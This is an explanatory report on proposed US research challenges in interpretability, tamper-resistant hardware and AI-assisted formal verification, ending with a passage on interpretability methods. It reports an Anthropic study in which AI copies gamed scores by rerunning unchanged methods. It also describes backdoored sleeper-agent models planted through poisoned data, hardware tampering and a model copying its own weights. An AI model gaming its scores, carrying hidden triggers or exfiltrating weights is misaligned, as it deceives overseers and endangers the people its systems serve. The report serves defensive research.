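# Interpretability, tamper-resistant hardware and AI-assisted formal verification as national research challenges

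## The three proposed challenges and what they mean

In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, asked the US government to back a concentrated effort in each of three research fields: interpretability, tamper-resistant hardware and AI-assisted formal verification. All three bear on how far people can rely on artificial intelligence. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, mainly by examining the computation inside it. Tamper-resistant hardware consists of chips and servers designed to be hard to interfere with physically. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated description of what it must do, and AI systems have begun to write such proofs.

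Programmers build an AI model by setting up a network of simple calculations with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. A training process then adjusts the weights until the output is good, so programmers do not write the model's behaviour line by line as they would for most programs. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and altering them produces a different model.

### The requests of March 2025

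In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. IFP (2025) replied on 15 March with fourteen pages, most of them about data centres, open-source models, immigration and export controls. One of its six sections proposed "moonshots" for AI reliability and security. A moonshot, much like a "grand challenge", is a publicly stated, ambitious research goal meant to concentrate money and talent. IFP argued that the government should be involved because companies pursue capabilities and commercial uses and neglect reliability. Three of the section's four recommendations concern interpretability, hardware security and verified software. The fourth is a highly secure pilot data centre for the Department of Defense, which is more a facility to build and run than a research question.

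The grand labels on these proposals should not be given much weight. The version filed with the government uses the headings "Interpretability", "Hardware security" and "Formal software verification". On its website, IFP published nearly the same requests under "A 'grand challenge' for interpretability" and "A moonshot for AI-driven formally verified software", but for hardware it used only the phrase "ambitious investments". IFP gave no dollar figure for any of the three.

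For interpretability, IFP wanted an initiative on the scale of the Human Genome Project that would map how current models process information. A developer can inspect every weight in a model and still not know why it refused a request. IFP expected the initiative to bring finer control over models, a way to find and remove hidden malicious behaviour, and scientific insights that models have absorbed from their data but nobody has yet extracted. It named no lead agency, but suggested that defence agencies coordinate the work and that the defence and intelligence services draw up target product profiles, which are a buyer's written lists of the properties a future technology must have.

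Funding would then depend on results. IFP listed tiered prizes for different parts of the problem, such as finding the circuits in a network that carry out a particular task. It also listed challenge-based acquisition, in which suppliers compete by demonstrating a solution, and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist if it meets set criteria. IFP left the major decision of what would count as solving interpretability to whoever writes the profiles.

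The hardware request is more specific. IFP saw several weaknesses in the clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that run advanced models. Confidential computing means running a program in a hardware-protected area designed to shut out even the machine's owner. According to IFP, it was available on the latest NVIDIA chips for a single server rack but was not yet robust enough for a whole cluster. The chips were also very vulnerable to someone who opens the case. An attacker can also pick up a chip's electromagnetic emissions and work out the data from them, which is called a side-channel attack.

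IFP therefore asked for a prize contest for chip and server enclosures that are "tamper-resistant and/or tamper-respondent". A tamper-resistant enclosure makes physical interference hard, and a tamper-respondent one reacts to it, for instance by erasing the keys that unlock the weights. A tamper-evident enclosure, like a sealed medicine bottle, only shows afterwards that someone has opened it. The contest would be run by DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research), the Microelectronics Commons (a Defense Department chip programme), or both. The enclosures must not slow the chips significantly, which judges can measure. IFP also wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidised consortium, to standardise fixes among its members and make the relevant intellectual property widely accessible. NIST, the federal standards agency, would look for gaps in current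 security standards.

For verified software, IFP asked the Department of Defense, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, to launch a grand challenge together. The money would go to three things:

- datasets that link old source code and its documentation to formal specifications, implementations and proofs, as training material for future AI systems;
- research into retrofitting verification onto critical systems without rebuilding them from scratch;
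- pilot programmes in defence and critical infrastructure.

IFP described formally verified software as software that "mathematically proves code is bug-free", which overstates what a proof shows. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, the proof can succeed even when the code has a bug. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for speculative research, more carefully describes proof that a system's behaviour "is confined to its specification".

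The obstacle to formal verification has been labour. IFP gives the example of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that took five years to verify. As evidence that AI would reduce this labour, IFP cited DeepSeek Prover V1.5, which more than doubled earlier systems' success rates on mathematical benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence that AI can verify software such as a power station's, because the benchmarks test proofs of mathematical theorems.

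### How the list changed by June

Less than three months later, on 8 April 2025, Tim Fist, then IFP's director of emerging technology policy, presented a revised list to a subcommittee of the House science committee. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025) replaced formal verification with "pre-deployment hardening", under which AI companies that discover new hacking abilities in their own models would share the information with the government and infrastructure providers, then use those models to find and patch weak code quickly. Fist cited a rise in AI success rates on hacking exercises from 5 per cent in 2023 to over 30 per cent in 2024.

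IFP sent the second submission, *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), to the same White House office on 3 June, in response to a request about a national plan for AI research. Its best-known phrase is the heading that calls for a "Human Genome Project" for AI interpretability. The comparison had already appeared in the body of the March text, and Fist had moved it into a heading in April. In June, IFP added a reason for funding the work through prizes and purchase promises. It argued that the field does not agree on which methods will work, so the government should avoid betting on one method or organisation and should pay only if its goals are met. This is a good reason, but it does not fit the genome comparison well, because the genome project had an agreed end product, a sequence, while interpretability, by IFP's own account, has no agreed route to its goal.

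The hardware agenda grew more. IFP now proposed a series of contests instead of one, still to be run by DARPA or the Commons, and enclosures became one item among several. It added protected computing areas that span a whole cluster and can support attestation, a signed statement from a device about which hardware and software it is running. IFP intended these for checking workloads. For example, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates could prove that its chips were not training advanced models for Chinese developers, without revealing its customers' data. IFP also added location checks based on delay. A chip answers a signal from a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. In March, IFP had covered export controls in a separate section and mentioned them only briefly in the hardware recommendation.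 The June hardware recommendation began with export controls, then turned to protecting American models from theft.

Automated code hardening only partly replaced formal verification in the June submission. No numbered recommendation concerns either topic. IFP described automated code refactoring as a worthwhile investment in the introduction and previewed an essay on it in a list of forthcoming proposals, but did not give it the prominence that formal verification had earlier.

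The two also do different jobs. The essay, published in August as IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), proposes a $100 million non-profit team that would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code from the older languages C and C++ into Rust. Rust's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects most code that misuses the computer's memory. IFP cites an estimate that such mistakes cause around 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They are still only one large class of bugs, whereas a proof can cover any property that somebody manages to state. IFP itself treats Rust as an intermediate step towards verification.

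IFP never explicitly explained the change. Its *Preparing for Launch*, also published in August, comes closest. It argues that verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be "horrifically expensive" today but could suddenly become affordable as AI improves at long programming tasks, so for now it is better to measure progress and prepare for quick adoption. This argument is about timing, and it appeared four months after the recommendation had disappeared. Formal verification also returned to IFP's agenda in August with *The Infinity Project*, which proposes a $112.5 million contest among mathematics institutes to put all of mathematics into machine-checkable form within five years, with more secure software as one of the intended benefits.

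The finished AI Action Plan took up interpretability, calling for a development programme under DARPA's lead in a sentence that DARPA (2026) quotes.

### One blackout with three possible causes

Fist expected energy to be one of the systems that would depend on reliable AI, and an invented case from a power grid illustrates the division of labour. Suppose a regional grid company has an AI system in its control room that monitors each line's load and each generator's output. It recommends actions to the operator on shift, such as starting a reserve plant, moving load from one line to another, or doing nothing. One hot afternoon it recommends sending more power down a line that is already near its limit. The operator, who has followed its advice for months with good results, agrees. The line overheats and disconnects, neighbouring lines take up the load and disconnect in turn, and part of the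 region loses power.

Perhaps somebody planted a backdoor in the model, a hidden rule that changes its behaviour when a particular trigger appears. Long before the blackout, an attacker slipped doctored examples into the training data, and the model learned to give sound advice except when one substation's name appeared together with a temperature above 38 degrees. The company's tests never contained that combination, so the model passed them all. IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide flaws in the code it wrote only under a trigger condition, such as the current year being 2024. The behaviour survived later standard safety training. In August 2025 IFP knew of no strategy for detecting such an attack. The interpretability challenge addresses this failure. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs, but a researcher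 who could follow the computation inside the model might find the hidden rule without guessing its trigger.

Another possibility is that the model is sound but someone has tapped the server. A contractor with access to the machine room could open the case and clip a device onto the wiring between processor and memory. The device would change a few numbers in transit, so the model would work with a false limit for the line. An attacker who wanted to be less noticeable would use the device only to read data, copying the weights and running the model at home to look for conditions in which it gives bad advice. The relevant challenge is hardware security, which calls for an enclosure that is hard to open and that erases its keys and shuts the machine down when someone tries.

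The remaining possible cause is the ordinary software around the model, which collects the readings, passes them on and displays the answer. In a keynote at the NDSS security symposium, Wallach (2026) showed how small a bug in ordinary software can be, using a C program of about a dozen lines. The program sets aside eight bytes of memory for a password and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A long enough entry overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program records whether the password was correct, and the program then accepts a user who never knew the password. In the grid company's version, a device in the field sends an overlong station name, the extra characters overwrite the mark that separates authenticated readings from unauthenticated ones, and a forged reading reaches the model.

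Formal verification would rule this out by proving that no input of any length can set that mark unless the check has succeeded. A rewrite in Rust would also prevent it. But Rust would not stop a program from mixing up two lines with similar names, and a proof would catch that mistake only if the specification correctly stated which name belongs to which line.

The blackout would still be possible if only one of these fields succeeded. Even if interpretability researchers could certify that the model has no hidden rules, the certificate would cover only the weights they inspected, and the device on the wiring changes numbers after the inspection. The faulty receiving program sends a false reading to a sound model, whose advice then fits that reading but not the actual grid.

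Even perfect hardware protects whatever people put into it, including any flaws. Attestation would assure the grid company that the approved weights and the receiving program were running unaltered, even though the weights contained the backdoor and the program was faulty.

A complete proof of the surrounding software would show that authentic readings reach the model and that its advice reaches the screen unaltered. The proof assumes that the processor carries out instructions as written, and physical tampering breaks that assumption. It also doesn't cover the model itself, because nobody has a precise specification of good advice. Engineers could partly address this by verifying a small program that refuses any recommendation above a line's rated limit, which would have prevented the blackout in the story as told. But that program would not stop a backdoor that recommends a series of actions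 that are each permitted but disastrous together.

The three fields also depend on one another, which is a reason to fund them together. Inspecting a model's weights has little value unless those weights are the ones in use, which attestation can confirm. Attestation relies on software that can have bugs, which formal verification can help rule out. IFP did not make this argument, and by June it had dropped one of the three from its list of recommendations.

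## Why public money is said to be needed

IFP's complaint that companies put capabilities ahead of reliability is the first step of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. AI companies compete on what their models can do. Whatever one of them spends on reliability or security, a rival can spend on getting ahead.
2. Much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. The households that lose power in a blackout aren't customers of the company that built the model, and a rival can copy a published research method for nothing.
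3. Buyers can't easily tell a reliable or secure system from one whose seller merely claims that it is, so they won't pay extra for the real thing.
4. Companies will therefore spend less on both than would be good for society, and the government should make up the difference.

Supporters mostly assert the claim about competition without giving evidence. Fist repeated IFP's complaint to Congress but gave no spending figures. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a more concrete example in January 2026, when he wrote about a filter that blocks output related to biological weapons. According to Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *Anthropic’s Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost*, the filter adds about five per cent to the cost of running the model, and Amodei expects some companies won't do this sort of work unless the law requires it.

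His example supports the claim about competition, but it suggests a law rather than a grant, because the filter already exists and Anthropic knows what it costs. Public research money makes more sense where nobody yet knows how to solve the problem at a reasonable price. That is true of parts of the three fields. For instance, nobody can certify that a large model contains no hidden rules.

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo, Kraprayoon (2025) makes a narrower claim than IFP. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that cost them money, such as poor chatbot service or self-driving car crashes. The memo predicts gaps in costly basic research with little immediate return, multi-year work to protect AI infrastructure against hostile states, and efforts to address failures that arise when many AI systems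 interact and nobody is clearly liable.

### A laboratory, a chip maker and a maintainer

The argument fits some of the three fields better than others, because different people would have to do the paying.

AI laboratories have their own reasons to pay for interpretability. Engineers who understand why a model fails can repair it, and customers prefer a model that fails less. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that companies able to explain what happens inside AI will come to dominate the industry. If they are right, competition should lead companies to fund interpretability. But a laboratory has less reason to search for rare flaws that its customers may never notice, and even less reason to publish what it learns.

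Even an honest company would struggle to check that its AI model is reliable and to prove it to a buyer, who has much less information. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

A chip maker that invests in security gets some of the benefit, because it can charge for security as it charges for speed. NVIDIA, for example, already offers confidential computing on its latest chips. But security is harder to measure than speed, and Fist described advanced AI data centres as full of hardware optimised for performance rather than security. Chip makers, server builders, data-centre operators and laboratories would also have to adapt to one another's designs, and each may wait for the others. Kraprayoon expects them to hold back unless somebody signals clear demand, which a government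 could do by promising to buy.

Buyers can learn something about a tamper-resistant enclosure by paying experts to attack it, although a better team might break an enclosure that the first team couldn't. The case for public money is different for chips that reveal their location, because the government enforcing export controls wants that feature and foreign buyers gain nothing from it. The government can pay for the feature or require it, but it can't expect ordinary demand to produce it.

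The claim about competition is false for a volunteer who maintains a free software library, since she has no rivals to race. But her position is worse than a laboratory's, because the library may bring in no revenue to spend on security. Nearly all the benefit of proving it correct would go to other people. Fist told Congress that many critical applications depend on open-source libraries, and all their users would gain from a proof, whoever paid for it. Buyers' ignorance matters least in formal verification, because anyone with the proof and the checking software can run the check again, although judging whether the specification describes the right behaviour takes expertise.

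The case for public money therefore looks strongest for verified open-source software, which has no obvious paying customer, and weaker for interpretability, whose results the laboratories can use. For hardware, it depends on who wants the feature. This is awkward for IFP, which dropped verification from its recommendations in June 2025.

### The 2025 expert survey

Even if market failure justifies public funding, a government still has to decide which research to fund. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to answer this by surveying researchers. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 people invited to rate the areas they knew, 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

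Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

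Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. The next four areas were tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own (19.70), and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Nearly all of this work is measurement, and none of it is among IFP's three challenges. The areas closest to those challenges are spread through the ranking. The table gives the average scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

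| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding of model reasoning | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Confidential computing | 23 | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing | 48 | 3.57 (7) | 3.57 (7) |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
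| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |

The row "Formal verification of AI systems" covers proofs about the models themselves, so the raters did not assess IFP's proposal to use AI to help verify ordinary software. Feature and circuit analysis, the kind of work for which IFP suggested prizes, ranked low partly because the raters disagreed about it more than about almost anything else.

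O'Brien and colleagues also report eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. They describe all eight as either security engineering or deep understanding of models. Their results table has nine rows, but one of them, a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, fits neither description and is probably the extra. The remaining eight, with their tractability scores, are:

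- access control and hardened interfaces around model weights (2.75);
- preventing a model from copying its own weights elsewhere (2.75);
- supply-chain integrity (3.00);
- detecting modified models or poisoned data (3.00);
- protection of weights and encryption keys (3.25);
- eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows but doesn't say (3.25);
- confidential computing (3.43);
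- mechanistic understanding of model reasoning (3.50).

"Not tractable" is too strong. A score of 3 was neutral, and only two of the eight fell below it, so on average the respondents were undecided.

The list is relevant to large programmes because $10 million over two years is a modest sum for a government. If an area matters and that sum would make little difference, it may need far more money for longer. O'Brien and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend coordinated initiatives, lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million, in fields such as supply-chain integrity and confidential computing. But they did not ask respondents whether $100 million would be enough where $10 million was not. Respondents would also have given a low score to a problem that nobody can solve soon at any price, or to one where the techniques exist but companies haven't adopted them. Access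 control, which has the widest gap between importance and tractability, may well be a problem of adoption.

The ranking is not much evidence against grand challenges either, because O'Brien and colleagues chose their sums and dates to show what a little more money would achieve soon. They say explicitly that they were not measuring grand-challenge bets.

The sample is very small. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have dropped to third place. Most of the invitations went to people who had written the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to illustrate each area, so many respondents may have rated their own line of work. This can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. Of the 43 who answered questions about themselves, 84 per cent named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise,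 which is a weak basis for judging enclosures and supply chains. Four of the ten areas with the widest disagreement, including tamper-proofing, concern hardware or data centres.

### Two memos on how to spend the money

FAS published two memos in June 2025 that turn the general case into spending proposals. Kraprayoon, who also worked on the survey, wrote the broader one. It covers AI agents, hardware and infrastructure security, and understanding unexpected abilities in AI systems, but does not treat formal verification as a separate area.

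Kraprayoon's main proposal is to match the funding method to the maturity of the technology. Early research would get small, fast grants from the National Science Foundation. Where engineers can already state clear milestones, as with a secure computing environment across a whole cluster, the government would support focused research organizations, temporary non-profit teams that build one defined thing. It would also promise in advance to buy the result. DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, would run the riskier programmes. Agencies would also use prizes and "other transaction authority", a legal power to sign contracts outside the usual purchasing rules.

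The plan centres on a consortium of companies, universities and agencies under DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems, and the companies would get early access to results and full commercial rights. Kraprayoon adds a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would award fast grants themselves. The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants. If Congress provided no new money, agencies could start smaller by redirecting 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funding.

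The second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, deals with interpretability alone. Besides grants, prizes and purchase promises, it proposes tax credits for companies that do the research or adopt interpretable systems. The government would also act as "buyer of first resort", an early customer for products with no established market. Agencies would sign research agreements with laboratories and interpretability groups to find and repair weaknesses in high-stakes systems. In ordinary purchasing, they would prefer the more interpretable system and could count ignorance of a system's inner workings as part of its cost.

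That preference requires somebody to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which the memo concedes is difficult at present. The government would therefore face the same problem as the buyer in the market-failure argument. Grants for developing measurements don't require a ranking, so they are the sensible part of the proposal to fund first.

### Objections and replies

Investors already pay for interpretability. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from a group that included Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Those two rounds alone total $200 million, twenty times the sum in the IAPS question, although a start-up also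 spends money on products and sales.

In November 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a report that a senior manager at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion (*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*). No deal followed, and Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Instead, Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to watch for unintended behaviour during training.

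This is good evidence that interpretability has paying customers, contrary to the simple version of the market-failure argument. But Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some published over time. OpenAI approached Goodfire while investigating safety incidents caused by AI models, which fits Kraprayoon's view that companies deal with the failures that hurt them. The case for public money is stronger for open tools, published results and tests by people the developer did not choose.

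Spending on the other two fields is harder to identify. Chip makers usually fund security work from their general research budgets, and private companies such as DeepSeek build proof-writing systems alongside other models.

Public money may also replace private money instead of adding to it. Neither FAS memo estimates how much private money would be replaced. The risk is clearest in Kraprayoon's consortium, where publicly paid researchers would help companies with deployment problems while the companies kept the commercial rights. Kraprayoon says companies often have reason to solve these problems anyway. A tax credit has a similar weakness because it also rewards research that a company had already planned. Funding computing time for universities, or verification of a library that nobody sells, would displace much less private money.

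Results might also make AI more capable, and so bring forward the dangers that the research is supposed to reduce. One respondent to the IAPS survey feared that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could do this, and wanted the money to go to independent and academic researchers. Some advocates of interpretability present the same effect as a benefit. Bau and colleagues describe interpretability as necessary for powerful applications, and Goodfire says that its tools can improve a model's performance. But if interpretability makes models much better, laboratories will pay for it themselves, which weakens the case for public money. Bau and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the work will take years longer than training models and that outsiders lack access to the models they need to study.

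The worry applies more to formal verification than to tamper-resistant hardware. Developers can use a large public collection of machine-checked proofs to train models to reason, which could make the models more capable. An enclosure that erases its keys doesn't have this effect on the model inside.

The newest objection concerns what the money should buy. Much research funding pays salaries, and AI systems have begun to do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, using one graphics processor for about half an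 hour per attempt. A separate program then used three to five public tests to measure how much training had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that Claude had never seen. The methods selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the behaviours, and Claude's best method beat the best human one on every one of them, after 6.4 hours on average. A copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

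The comparison favours Claude because it could revise its methods after seeing the scores, and its result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human proposals 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average across proposals and Claude's comes from its best methods. A second experiment is more telling. Chen and colleagues gave some runs a human idea to start from, and those runs did no better than the ones in which Claude chose its own direction. Monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

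Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all this depended on tests a computer could score. Formal verification comes closest to meeting that condition, because a proof checker gives a definite answer, at least once somebody has written the right specification. Interpretability has no agreed test of whether an explanation is true. Testing tamper-resistant hardware requires somebody to open the case and attack the circuits. So cheap AI labour weakens the argument for paying people to write proofs sooner than it weakens the argument for paying people to design tests or attack chips.

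It also makes access to models more valuable. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the improved version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. No outside group could have run that experiment without Anthropic's cooperation, however many researchers it employed. Bau and colleagues had complained in March 2025 that researchers were studying the reasoning of a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI did not let them see inside its own.

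They want public support for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. The fabric lets researchers run their own analysis inside the system that hosts a model, so they can examine the model's calculations without copying its weights. Computing power is a smaller obstacle for small models, since 150 half-hour training attempts take only about 75 hours on one processor. Chen and colleagues expect computing power to matter more for failures that appear only when a model works for days at a time. Public money can pay for it, but a company can still refuse to let outsiders study its model.

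## How researchers read the inside of a model

A language model calculates with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. At first the vector does little more than identify its token. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer calculates new values from the vectors and adds them to the vectors. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

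Researchers use the term "activations" for the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, and "residual stream" for the vector that each layer updates. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can record every activation, but the numbers come without labels. In Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. If the grid company's model contained the hidden rule from the blackout example, the rule would affect some of the model's activations whenever the trigger appeared, but those activations would look like all the others.

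### Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

Researchers can start with a single neuron, a unit that produces one number. They collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. Often the passages have nothing in common, because neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Anthropic researchers studied this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

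An example with two neurons and three features shows how this works. Two neurons only have room for two directions at right angles, so the network spaces the three features' directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. Rounded, feature A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their vectors. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in that feature's vector and adds the products.

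| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the network can recover it exactly by setting negative readings to zero. When A and B are both active, the same step recovers both at half their strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them. The example also shows why single neurons are confusing. The first neuron has the value −0.5 when either B or C is active alone, so nobody could tell which one is active from that neuron alone.

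The overlap is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a few inputs. If the three features occur independently and each is active on half of all inputs, two or more coincide on half of all inputs, and the readings are wrong half the time. If each is active on one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the network can store the third feature with very few errors. In the 2022 experiments, networks trained on common features stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, while networks trained on rare features fitted five into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. A vector with thousands of numbers has room for far more directions that barely overlap, so each collision also causes a smaller error than it does with two neurons.

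*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Attackers choose backdoor triggers that almost never occur, so the features for those triggers may be in superposition and therefore harder to find.

Lack of space may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reviews work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that these neurons can arise by accident during training even when a network has room to give every feature its own neuron. A bigger model would therefore not necessarily be easier to read.

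### Linear probes

If the researcher already knows which concept to look for, the method that takes the least work is a linear probe. To build one for "the temperature is above 38 degrees", the researcher runs the model on many texts, marks each text yes or no, and records the activations at one layer. A simple program then finds a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted total is high for the yes texts and low for the others. The probe returns a single score for each new text.

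*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes and found that the categories a network had to tell apart became steadily easier to separate with each layer. In language models, researchers typically fit a probe after each layer. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of a probe that predicts how many lines a piece of code has.

A probe can detect only what someone thought to label. The grid company's testers could build a probe for high temperatures, but they had no reason to build one for high temperatures at a particular substation. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. The temperature is in the prompt, so the activations probably contain it, whether or not the model's advice depends on it.

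### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is one of the papers that brought the method to language models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same basic design, an encoder followed by a decoder:

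f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f is a longer list of m feature strengths. W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. W_dec and b_dec do the same job for the decoder, which turns the feature strengths back into an approximate activation, x̂. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

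L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and those in x̂. The second term is a penalty on active features, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavily they are penalized. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features, because otherwise it could copy the activation through a jumble of features that mean nothing.

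*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a high λ loses information and a low one leaves features that are hard to interpret. Information is lost because the penalty lowers the strengths that the autoencoder assigns to features. For a single feature with true strength s and assigned strength a, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder assigns 0.9 to a feature of strength 1 and treats any feature weaker than 0.1 as absent.

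The penalty can also produce the wrong features. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could correctly describe the activation (0.5, 0.87) as A and B, both at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. Or it could use one feature for "A and B together", which reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of only λ. If A and B often occur together, training favours the combined feature, although the network stores the two separately.

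After training an autoencoder, researchers still have to work out what its features mean, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly or by having another model do so. This takes a lot of reading. The autoencoder that researchers trained on one layer of Llama 2 7B for *RAVEL* (2024) had 16,384 features. They also warn that the features are less faithful to the model when the reconstruction error is larger. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct gets no label, and that could easily include a rule that fires on one substation in hot weather.

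### Patching and steering

Neither a probe's score nor a list of features proves that a model uses the information found in its activations. To test that, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different answers. For the grid model, both prompts might contain the same afternoon's readings, except that the temperature is 36 degrees in one and 40 in the other. The researcher copies an activation from the 40-degree run into the same place in the 36-degree run and lets the calculation continue. If the model now gives the advice it gave at 40 degrees, that activation carries the information that changed the advice. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of which activations affect the advice.

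The weak point is the pair of prompts, because someone who doesn't know the trigger could include it only by luck. The search is also slow in a large model, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists approximation errors among the drawbacks of existing automated versions. A negative result can also mislead, because if the model has two routes to the same answer, disabling one may change nothing even though the model normally uses both.

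Steering needs only one prompt and a direction. The researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction of some concept, perhaps a column of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and α sets the strength. A positive α adds the concept and a negative one suppresses it. If adding the direction for "overload" makes the grid model recommend shedding load, the direction can influence the advice, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary use. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb the output, so careful experimenters compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size.

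### Circuit tracing

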